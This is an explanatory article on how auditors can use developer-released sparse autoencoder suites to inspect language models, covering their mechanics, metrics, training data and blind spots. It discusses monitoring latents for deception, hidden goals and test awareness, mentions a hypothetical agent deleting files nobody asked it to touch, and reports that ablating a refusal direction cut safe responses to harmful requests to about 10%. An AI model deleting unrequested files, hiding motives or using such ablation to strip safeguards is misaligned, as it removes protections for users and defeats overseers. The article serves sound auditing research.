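# Using developer-released sparse autoencoders in independent audits of language models

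## What a sparse autoencoder is and what an auditor does with one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network in a form people can search. An SAE for a language model takes the long list of numbers that the model computes at some point in its processing and approximates it as a sum of a few patterns from a learned set of thousands or millions. Many of these patterns correspond to something recognisable in the text, such as a language, a topic or a turn of phrase. Some AI companies and universities now publish suites, which are collections of trained SAEs for a particular family of models.

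Suites of SAEs are attractive to auditors, meaning anyone outside the developer (the organisation that trained the model) who wants to examine the model, because they are free to download, while training SAEs for every layer of a modern model is expensive. But a downloaded SAE is a measuring instrument built by someone else, sometimes the company under audit. How much an auditor can rely on it depends first on what it computes.

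### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In between, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. These numbers are the model's activations. They change with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer, the standard language model design, as a stack of blocks that update a running total called the residual stream. The stream starts as a vector the model looks up for each token. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both compute their output from the stream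 and add it back in. After the last block, the model converts the stream into next-token probabilities. The stream has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per token.

An SAE covers one site, which is a single component of a single layer. The usual choices are the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after both. An SAE is also specific to one version of the model. Developers first train a base model on a large amount of text (pretraining), then train it further into a chat model, which behaves as an assistant. The two have the same architecture but different weights, so the same sentence produces somewhat different activations in each. Auditors mostly care about the chat model because people use that one.

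### Why single neurons are hard to read

Activations are hard to interpret by looking at their numbers one at a time. In the residual stream, there is little reason to expect this to work. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behavior, so no single coordinate is special. Inside an MLP, the coordinates, called neurons, are less arbitrary because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, but they are also hard to read. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are not unusual. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Geva and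 colleagues counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in another small model.

The leading explanation is superposition. If concepts correspond to directions in activation space rather than to single neurons, a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. The network represented only the two most important features when all five were present most of the time, but it represented more when each feature was rare, using directions that were not at right angles. These directions interfere, so when one feature is active, its neighbours also appear slightly active, but rare features are seldom active together and a nonlinear function can filter out the small false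 signals.

Recovering thousands of concept strengths from a few hundred numbers is impossible in general, because there are more unknowns than equations. It becomes feasible if only a handful of the strengths are nonzero on any given token, which is what SAEs assume.

### From an activation to latents and back

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers into a much longer list $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

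$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are matrices of learned weights, the $b$ terms are learned offsets (biases), and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each of the $M$ units is called a latent. Latent $i$ has a row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines when and how strongly it fires, and a column $d_i$ in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The columns together are called the dictionary. The SAE approximates $x$ as a fixed offset plus $f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$, with few nonzero terms.

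Dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from an MLP with 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

A small example shows the arithmetic, which is the same at any size. The activation is $x = (2, 1, 1)$, and the dictionary has five latents. The biases are zero, and each encoder row equals the direction its latent writes. For each latent, the encoder multiplies $x$ by that direction entry by entry and adds the products to get a pre-activation, the raw score before $\sigma$ is applied. In this example, $\sigma$ sets every score below 0.5 to zero.

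| Latent | Direction it writes | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0 |

Two latents fire. The decoder adds their contributions, 2.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.4 × (0, 0.6, 0.8), and gets (2, 0.84, 1.12). The leftover error is (0, 0.16, −0.12), with a squared length of 0.04. This error is 0.2 times the direction of latent 3, the weak signal that the cut-off removed.

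### How training makes the list sparse

Researchers fit the weights by minimising a loss over billions of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The left-hand term is the squared error. $S$ is a penalty for using many latents, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. Suppose $S$ is the number of active latents. In the toy case, letting latent 3 through as well would remove the error but add a third active latent, so the loss would go from $0.04 + 2\lambda$ to $3\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 0.04, the loss is lower with latent 3 inactive. Whoever trains the SAE therefore decides, by choosing $\lambda$, how weak a signal has to be before the dictionary drops it.

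Early SAEs used the ReLU rule, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Applied to the table, it would let four latents fire, including 3 and 5. The only way to stop those two from firing is to lower the biases. Lowering them by 0.5, for example, also reduces latents 1 and 2 to 1.5 and 0.9. The right latents then fire, but too weakly, and the squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.54. The penalty usually used with ReLU makes this worse. It is the L1 norm, the sum of all the latents' outputs. Standard training methods handle it easily, but it penalizes a latent's strength as well as its presence. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies this shrinkage as a main source of lost accuracy.

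TopK, the rule Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the $k$ highest scores on each token and zeroes the rest. With $k = 2$, it keeps latents 1 and 2 at full strength. It needs no penalty because the rule fixes how many latents fire. However, a latent can be zeroed merely because others scored higher on the same token. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) avoid this by training with TopK and then switching to a fixed cut-off, chosen so that $k$ latents fire on average.

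JumpReLU is the cut-off rule in the table, except that each latent has its own learned threshold. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero. The penalty is the number of active latents. Because this number changes in jumps, ordinary training gives no signal about which way to move a threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this by using scores very close to the threshold to estimate how the average loss would change if the threshold moved. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents.

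### What L0, FVU and delta loss measure

People who publish SAEs generally report three figures. The first is L0, the average number of latents active on a token (2 in the toy case). A low L0 means there are few latents to inspect per token, but it does not measure whether those latents correspond to anything a person would recognise.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures the error. It is the average squared error of the SAE divided by the average squared error of a trivial alternative, which is to output the mean activation $\bar{x}$ every time:

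$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. He et al. report a similar-sounding "explained variance" that divides the error by the squared length of $x$ rather than by its squared distance from the mean. By that formula, the toy SAE misses 0.04 out of 6, or 0.7%. If the mean activation were (1, 1, 1), the FVU formula would give 4% for the same token. FVU also treats errors of equal size alike, whether or not the model uses the missing part.

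Delta loss is meant to capture that last point. The tester runs the model on ordinary text, replaces the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the later layers on it, and records how much worse the model predicts the next token. The raw number is hard to interpret, and rescaling it can make the SAE look better than it is. Gao and colleagues inserted their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 and scored 98.2% on a scale where 0% means erasing the activation. With the SAE in place, though, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

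Delta loss is also an average over whatever text the tester chose, so a behaviour that appears once in a million tokens barely changes it, even if the SAE misses that behaviour completely. The choice of text also affects the result. One of He and colleagues' SAEs raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model, but by only 0.090 in the chat model on chat data. They warn against reading the smaller increase as a better fit, since predictions on chat data may just be harder to disturb.

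A dictionary could score perfectly on all three figures and still be useless. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an infinitely large dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation. Its L0 would be 1 and its error zero, but nobody would learn anything from it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) states that researchers have no agreed measure of a good SAE.

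### What an auditor does with an SAE

Errors in an SAE matter least when an auditor uses it to suggest what to investigate. Suppose an AI agent has deleted files that nobody asked it to touch. The auditor feeds the transcript back through the model, lists the latents that fired just before the deletion, and reads their labels, which are short descriptions usually written by another language model. If a label mentions instructions to tidy up, the auditor can write new prompts with and without such instructions and see whether the agent deletes files again. The evidence then comes from the agent's behaviour rather than the SAE, so a bad suggestion wastes only an afternoon.

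An auditor may instead start from a named concept and ask whether the model represents it. Gao and colleagues used a version of this to grade their own SAEs. They assembled 61 sets of text, each sorted into examples with and without some property, such as positive sentiment. For each property, they fitted a simple classifier to each latent's score alone and kept the latent that best separated the two groups. An auditor could do the same for deception, or for the model's awareness that someone is testing it, and then monitor the selected latent while the model works. Bricken and colleagues list such monitoring among the things a good decomposition would allow, along with intervention, in which the researcher forces a latent up or down and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from its label. Intervention gives stronger evidence than monitoring, because a latent can fire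 alongside a behaviour without contributing to it.

The most demanding use is to support a claim that something is absent. An auditor searches the dictionary for latents related to a concept X, such as hidden goals, runs the model through many tasks, sees none of those latents fire, and reports a null finding. Confirming that a concept is present takes one working latent, but a null finding depends on four conditions. The dictionary has to contain a latent for X at the site the auditor chose, that latent has to fire when the model uses X, the auditor has to recognise it by its label, and some of the tasks have to bring X into play. If any condition fails, the auditor sees the same result as for a model without X. McDougall and colleagues still list as an open problem whether SAEs can verify that a model is not planning deceptively or pursuing hidden goals.

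### Two kinds of auditor

Auditors differ in how much access they have to a model. Some are outside evaluators who examine a lab's model, often before or during its use inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess the company's models from within. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or the controls on them. These evaluators have expertise and time, but work under access rules agreed with the lab. If the model's weights are private, they can only use an SAE that the lab provides or allows them to train.

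The other kind is a person or small organisation running an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, as a personal agent. Privacy is a common motive. TechRadar's August 2026 guide, *How to self-host your own AI agent*, points out that commercial agents send a user's files and prompts through servers the user does not control. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026), the founder of a small software business, describes running Alibaba's Qwen models on the business's own graphics card. The card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis still does not trust the model to work unsupervised, because it gets stuck in loops and makes things up. Such a user holds the weights and can attach any SAE that fits them without asking permission, but rarely has the money or expertise to train a full set. In practice, the choice is between a published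 suite and no SAE at all.

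## Who made the published suites, and from what data

Auditors can choose from five main ready-made suites, but the model's developer made only three of them. Google DeepMind released the earliest, Gemma Scope, for its own Gemma 2 models at the end of July 2024. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe in unusual detail how they built it. Google DeepMind released its successor, Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3 in December 2025. Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers seven of the team's own models.

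Groups outside Meta made the other two, which cover Meta's models. Llama Scope (He et al., October 2024) came from Fudan University and research institutes in Shanghai, so it is not a developer release, though its name makes it easy to mistake for one. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability services, released *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*. It is a single SAE rather than a suite, but Llama 3.3 70B is about twice the size of the largest model that any of the other four covers.

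| Suite and maker | Models | Sites | Latents per SAE | Training text | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, by the developer (Google DeepMind) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B base; a few layers of 27B base and 9B chat | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | 16K to 1M | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text | The text |
| Gemma Scope 2, by the developer (Google DeepMind) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat | The same three, at every layer | 16K and 262K; up to 1M at four layers | Same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text; for chat, public prompts with Gemma's replies | The pretraining text |
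| Qwen-Scope, by the developer (Alibaba) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, six base and one chat | Residual stream, at every layer | 32K to 128K | In-house pretraining data | The text |
| Llama Scope, by Fudan University and Shanghai institutes | Llama-3.1-8B base | Every layer and sublayer | 32K and 128K | SlimPajama, a public corpus | Nothing major: text, weights and training code are public |
| Llama 3.3 70B SAE, by Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B chat | Residual stream, layer 50 only | Not stated on the release page | LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chats | Latents Goodfire judged harmful |

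### Layers, sites and widths

A null finding is informative only if the suite has a latent for the concept at the site the auditor reads, so auditors first need to check which sites a suite covers. Goodfire's SAE covers one layer out of 80, with an L0 of 121. An auditor who uses it can't see what the model computes in its last 30 layers.

DeepMind's suite is at the other extreme, with more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million latents in its main release. Lieberum and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to trace how latents in one layer affect latents in the next, which requires an SAE at every step. They trained each SAE at several settings of the sparsity penalty, for a total of more than 2,000. However, they covered only three of the 46 layers in the largest model, Gemma 2 27B.

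Gemma Scope 2 covers all 188 layers across the five sizes of Gemma 3. At each layer, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites, with two widths and two levels of sparsity, for a total of 2,256 SAEs. They then made a second version of each for the chat models. At four layers of each model (25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through), they offer more options, with up to a million latents in the residual stream and a target L0 of 10, 50 or 150. For one combination of width and L0 at these layers, they also trained extra copies that differ only in their random seed, so an auditor can compare them to see how much of a dictionary is due to chance.

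The release also contains transcoders and crosscoders, which are related to SAEs. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation, and a crosscoder takes in activations from several layers at once. Both are mainly used to trace computations from layer to layer. For finding latents tied to a behaviour, the DeepMind team's post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual-stream SAEs from the four-layer sets, with 262K latents and an L0 of 30 to 60.

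The documentation needs careful reading. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for the 4B chat model's SAEs, at one point describes the SAEs in its residual-stream folder as trained on the 270M base model. That sentence looks copied from another page. An auditor would quickly notice if the SAEs really were for the 270M model, because the two models' activations have different lengths. But an auditor who confused the base and chat SAEs of one model would see no error, since both accept the same vectors, and would get slightly worse readings.

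Alibaba's Qwen team released a simpler suite of 544 SAEs in 14 groups, for models from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. It trained one SAE per layer, only on the residual stream, at an L0 of 50 or 100. Most have 16 times as many latents as the activation has numbers, so the dictionaries for Qwen3.5-27B have 80K latents, compared with 262K at every layer for the similarly sized Gemma 3 27B. The team trained wider SAEs, with 128K latents on activations of only 2,048 numbers, for its two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a small part of the network.

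Llama Scope's 256 SAEs cover four positions in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 blocks, with two widths at each position. For an auditor of that model, the coverage is as thorough as DeepMind's, but the suite includes only one model size and one version. Goodfire published an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B in addition to the one for the 70B model.

### The text behind each dictionary

Training text matters because an SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations that text produces, so nothing in training favors a latent for a concept that never appears in it. An auditor would therefore want to know what the text contained, but nobody outside the company can check this for the three developer suites.

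Lieberum and colleagues used text drawn from the same mixture of sources as the pretraining data for Gemma 1, which is a generation older than the models they studied. They describe the text as predominantly English. The narrowest SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent ones on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. McDougall and colleagues used the pretraining mixture of Gemma 3, the model they studied. Google has published neither mixture, so an auditor worried about instructions hidden in software logs, for example, can't find out whether the SAEs were trained on any such logs.

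The Qwen team gives less. Its account of the training describes the text only as in-house pretraining data and includes no token count.

He and colleagues used SlimPajama, a cleaned-up public collection of web pages, code, books and papers. Anyone can search it for text relevant to an audit, or train another SAE on the same data. But Meta did not train Llama on SlimPajama. He and colleagues had no access to Meta's training data, so they had to guess how closely SlimPajama matched it. A developer can train SAEs on text that matches its model's training data, but can also keep that text secret.

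Goodfire collected activations while Llama 3.3 70B processed LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations that people had with 25 chatbots in 2023, and used no pretraining text. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, were surprised by how broad a range of concepts came out of internet chat, including clusters of latents for biomedicine, physics and programming. They also say that their SAEs capture only a fraction of what the model computes, partly because the dataset was limited.

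Developers exclude some activations from SAE training even when the text that produced them is in the dataset. Lieberum and colleagues left out those on the tokens that mark the start and end of each document. The Qwen team filtered out activations with extremely large norms, which occurred most often on the first token of a sequence in two of its models. These choices are sensible because a few very large vectors can dominate the squared error. But an auditor who runs a whole transcript through one of these SAEs should ignore the latents that fire on the excluded tokens, because the SAE wasn't trained on anything like them.

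### Which suites fit a chat model

The suites differ most in how well they fit the chat model, the version that auditors usually examine.

The first Gemma Scope has chat SAEs for one model, Gemma 2 9B, at three layers. Lieberum and colleagues trained them on the chat model's activations over the same pretraining documents as before, not over conversations. They formatted each document as a user message by putting the marker for a user's turn before it and the marker for the model's reply after it.

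McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for chat models on real dialogue. They took user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and from oasst1, a public set of conversations written by volunteers, and had each Gemma chat model write its own replies so that the SAEs would train on the model's behavior in use. They started each SAE as a copy of the base model's SAE and trained it further on these dialogues. Earlier work at DeepMind had suggested that few latents need replacing in the move from base to chat. Starting from the base SAE saves compute and lets researchers compare a chat latent directly with the base latent it came from. It also means that most of each chat dictionary's contents come from pretraining text.

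Goodfire trained its SAE directly on activations from the Llama chat model. On its release page, Goodfire does not mention rewriting the replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M. If it used them unchanged, the activations came from running Llama on answers that other, mostly weaker chatbots had given more than a year earlier, and the training data included little or no text generated by the Llama model itself.

The remaining models are the Qwen models, which matter to people who run agents at home. Of these, only Qwen3.5-27B has SAEs trained on its chat version. Someone whose graphics card can run nothing larger than the 9B model has to apply a base-model SAE to a chat model. The same is true for anyone who audits the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope.

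### Latents and labels that the makers left out

Of the four makers, only Goodfire reports removing latents because of what they represent. McGrath and colleagues report that about 3.5% of latents were removed for the 70B model and about 30% for the 8B model. Both figures include dead latents, which never fire, so the share removed for content is smaller by an unknown amount. Most of the harmful latents related to graphic descriptions of criminal content, which the SAEs had learned from the chat data.

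Goodfire had an understandable reason to remove some latents, since those that detect violent content can also be used to make a model produce it. But if an auditor searches the published dictionary and finds no latent for planning an assault, for example, the reason may be that Goodfire removed it. Goodfire offers the full version to safety researchers on request. Anyone auditing a model for violence or crime should request it before reporting that a latent is absent.

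An SAE's weights can be used without labels, but the SAE is then very hard to search. Goodfire directed users to its own commercial software for the labels to its 70B SAE. In late 2025 Neuronpedia, a free website where people can browse and search the latents of published SAEs, added that SAE with labels of its own. The site initially offered much less for Qwen-Scope. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), a newsletter post from May, lists pages and labels for one middle layer in each of three Qwen models. For any other layer, an auditor would have had to produce the labels or find them elsewhere.

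### What the releases cost, and what they save

Only DeepMind has given figures for the cost of a whole suite. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI spent on training GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) offered a second yardstick when it announced the release, about 15% of the compute for training Gemma 2 9B. (This leaves out the cost of running the larger model that Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate.)

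Training the SAEs also required a lot of storage. To train SAEs at a site, DeepMind first ran the model over billions of tokens and saved every activation to disk. An activation of Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 numbers at four bytes each, so 8 billion activations from one site in one layer take up roughly 100 tebibytes. The activations from all sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models took up about 17 pebibytes, and those for the full project about 20. Lieberum and colleagues needed the same activations repeatedly to try different levels of sparsity, and they found that storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them. The disks also had to be fast, because training a single SAE on the 9B model without delays meant reading more than a gibibyte every second.

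For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and trained over a trillion parameters. The main text of their technical paper doesn't include a figure for total compute.

An auditor who downloads a suite skips all of this, and each SAE is small enough to run on one machine. An SAE with 262K latents for Gemma 3 27B has about 2.8 billion weights and takes up 11 gigabytes at full precision. Lieberum and colleagues tested their own SAEs at half precision and found a negligible difference, so 6 gigabytes will probably be enough. SAELens, a free software library, can load an SAE in a few lines of code.

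In an example from the Qwen team, a Qwen3 model answering an English prompt switched to Chinese partway through. The team ranked the latents by how strongly they fired on the faulty response and found a Chinese-language latent, number 6159, near the top. When they suppressed it, the answer stayed in English. Anyone with the model's weights and the matching SAE can follow the same steps to investigate another failure, without the expense of training an SAE.

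Using released SAEs saves the most in audits that cover many layers. An auditor who already knows which layer to read needs only one SAE, and training one costs a tiny fraction of what DeepMind spent. Outsiders could not rebuild the Gemma or Qwen suites exactly on any budget, because the text used to train them is unavailable.

### DeepMind's view of its own release

In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind called SAEs immature and wrote that there was no consensus on a reliable measure of their quality. The Gemma Scope 2 paper repeats this almost word for word, so the statement may be left over from the earlier paper, but nothing else in the new one suggests that anyone had settled the question in the meantime. Both papers report L0, FVU and delta loss, mostly on text from the same unpublished mixture that the SAEs were trained on. Neither gives a score above which a suite is fit for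 an audit, which would be hard to do without an agreed measure.

DeepMind has also "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, though the team hopes the release will be useful to others. McDougall and colleagues are still interested in tracing computations through large models and in practical jobs such as debugging strange behaviour, but they are less excited about inventing new kinds of SAE.

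DeepMind's public announcement is much more enthusiastic. In it, the company compares the suite to a microscope, describes seeing what models are "thinking about", and hopes that researchers will use the tools to audit AI agents. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since a team can lose interest in improving a tool and still think it worth using. But the more cautious technical paper is the better source for an auditor who wants to cite DeepMind on how far to trust the suite.

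The shift in priorities helps an auditor predict which models will get a suite in future, but it is of little use in judging the SAEs that already exist.

### Newer models, and tools from other labs

Google has since released Gemma 4, but its *Gemma Scope* documentation page presents the suite for Gemma 3 as the current version. The Gemma 4 SAEs on Neuronpedia date from June 2026 and are by David Chanin, a co-author of the site's newsletter. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* includes one with 131K latents at layer 30 of the 31B model, and Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* page lists one with 65K latents at layer 17 of a much smaller model.

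Outside researchers have also made SAEs for other recent models. Neuronpedia hosts SAEs by Andy Arditi for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and SAEs by Chanin and Bartosz Cywinski for Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Adam Karvonen made SAEs for four Qwen3 models, including the 14B and 32B versions missing from Alibaba's own suite. The Llama Scope team made a set for a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. These makers have no stake in how the models look, which an auditor may consider an advantage. But Karvonen's SAEs, like Cywinski's, cover a single middle layer of each model, so they are closer in scope to Goodfire's release than to DeepMind's.

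Releases of new SAEs may be slowing. Neuronpedia's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, announced more SAEs in May and June 2026. Its headlines from July to November are about other ways of interpreting a model, such as through attention heads, individual neurons or a technique called the Jacobian lens.

One of these alternatives, the natural language autoencoder, comes from a frontier lab and works on its competitors' models. It consists of two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) came with trained versions for several open models. According to Lin and Chanin, the two that anyone can use on Neuronpedia are for Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, both of which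 also have published SAEs.

Anthropic tested the method on a version of its own Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had deliberately trained to have a hidden motive. An auditor using the method uncovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. The higher rate is still low, given that the motive was planted. The method's descriptions also sometimes mention details that are not in the text, and each one takes hundreds of tokens to write, so it is impractical to describe every token of a long transcript. An SAE can scan the whole transcript with little compute, so an auditor of either model could use it to pick out the few tokens worth describing.

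## How an honestly made suite can miss what an auditor is looking for

Even if an SAE's developers trained it carefully and removed nothing on purpose, it may lack a latent for the concept an auditor cares about, or have one that fails to activate when it should. (Deliberate omissions, like Goodfire's, raise other problems.) The usual quality scores don't reveal either failure, for simple arithmetic reasons.

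### Why average scores hide a missing concept

Suppose the activations at some site have a mean squared length of 100, and the model marks a rare concept by adding a vector of length 1 on one token in 10,000. An SAE without a latent for that concept leaves the vector in its error. If the vector is at right angles to the rest of the error, the squared error on those tokens rises by 1, and the average over all tokens rises by 0.0001. To get the change in FVU, divide by the variance, which is about 100 if the mean activation is close to zero:

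$$\Delta\text{FVU} = \frac{1^2 \times 10^{-4}}{100} = 10^{-6}.$$

Dropping the vector raises an FVU of 0.2 to 0.200001, a difference that rounding would hide. A vector five times as long would make up about a quarter of the squared length of the activations it appears in, yet dropping it would raise the FVU by only 0.000025. Delta loss has the same weakness, because even if the omission raised the loss by a full unit on every affected token, the average would rise by only 0.0001.

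Training minimises the same kind of average, so learning the rare latent reduces the loss very little. A latent of equal strength that fires on one token in 100 removes 100 times as much error, so a dictionary of limited size will tend to include that one instead. Much of the evidence on mismatched SAEs consists of such averages, so good results are weaker evidence than they appear.

### SAEs for the base model, audits of the chat model

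A base model's SAE usually performs almost as well, on average, when applied to the chat model. He et al. ran the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 chat histories from a public dataset and applied 64 of their base-model SAEs, two for each layer's residual stream. Only the pair at the last layer did clearly worse on L0 or delta loss.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models and then swapped them. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base SAE raised the prediction loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the chat model's own SAE. It left 39% of the variance unexplained rather than 31%, and used 126 latents per token rather than 101. A small Qwen model gave similar results. But the base SAE failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights are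 unusually far apart. Its error there was about 16 times what it would have been if it had always output the mean activation. An auditor therefore can't assume that a base SAE will transfer to a chat model without testing that pair.

These figures also leave out activations with extremely large norms, which were under 1% of the total and came mostly from the first token of a text and newlines. The base SAEs reconstructed them so badly that including them raised Mistral's unexplained share from 39% to 68%.

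Kissane and colleagues repaired the Mistral base SAE by training it on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, far fewer than the 800 million used to train an SAE from scratch. With the large activations included, the repaired SAE left 35% of the variance unexplained, close to the 31% for the one trained from scratch. They did not check whether its latents were as easy to interpret.

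An auditor who moves from a base model to a chat model usually changes the text as well, from documents to conversations. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used SAEs for six base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters to measure the two effects separately. Switching from web text to chats raised the FVU by about 5%, and switching to the chat model's weights added another 2% to 3%. The FVU hardly rose for the two Qwen2.5 models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

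A dictionary can reconstruct activations from two versions of a model well while using different latents for each. Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through both versions of each model they studied and selected the tokens whose activations differed most between versions, about 13% to 17% of all tokens depending on the layer. On these tokens, the latents active in both versions made up only 10% to 50% of those active in either.

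Galichin and colleagues then looked at refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had found a single "refusal direction" in chat models, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Removing it from the activations stops the model from refusing. Galichin and colleagues ranked the latents by how much more they fired on harmful requests, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only five of the top 64 were on both lists. They used each list to build an approximate refusal direction and removed it from the chat model. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat list, but only to about 70% with the base list.

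The dictionary had usable latents for refusal, but an auditor who chose them by studying the base model would have monitored mostly the wrong ones. Choosing latents by running the model under audit is safer, but it works only if the base dictionary contains the right directions, and researchers disagree about how often chat training creates new ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) note in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that earlier work had found chat concepts with no direction in the base model, but their paper is about artifacts in the method used for such comparisons.

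### Training text without the relevant situations

The Mistral results suggest that the text matters more than the version of the model. The chat model's own SAE left 31% of the variance unexplained on the Pile, the public text collection used to train the SAE, and 46% on the model's replies to about 50 instructions. Replacing it with the base model's SAE had raised the unexplained share by only 8 percentage points.

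The same group tested this directly in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024). They trained two SAEs on the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, with the same settings and 400 million tokens each. One used text from the Pile, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of chatbot conversations that Goodfire also used. Their average scores on chat data were not far apart. The Pile SAE explained 75% of the variance, and the chat-data SAE explained 81%.

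The gap was much larger for the refusal direction. The group needed more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to rebuild that direction better than a single latent from the chat-data SAE did. The chat-data SAE's top latents fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Of the Pile SAE's top three, one fired mostly at the end of the assistant's replies and another on line breaks in text about chemistry. An auditor who read those two would be unlikely to connect them with refusal.

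The group also trained SAEs on the base model, and one trained on chats captured the refusal direction better than a chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. They argue that harmful instructions are rare in web text, so an SAE with about 32,000 latents has no room for one dedicated to them, although it has room for a general latent for harmful subjects. As support, they cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which adding synthetic text about bioweapons to the training mix produced more latents on that subject.

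The experiment used one very small model, with one SAE per dataset, and the SAEs used the older ReLU rule. Still, the result raises a concern about some of the published suites. The group trained the Pile SAE on documents formatted as user messages, as Lieberum and colleagues did for the Gemma 2 9B chat SAEs. The Gemma SAEs might therefore also represent refusal poorly, unless their greater width compensates for the training text. Gemma Scope 2's further training on real dialogue should help.

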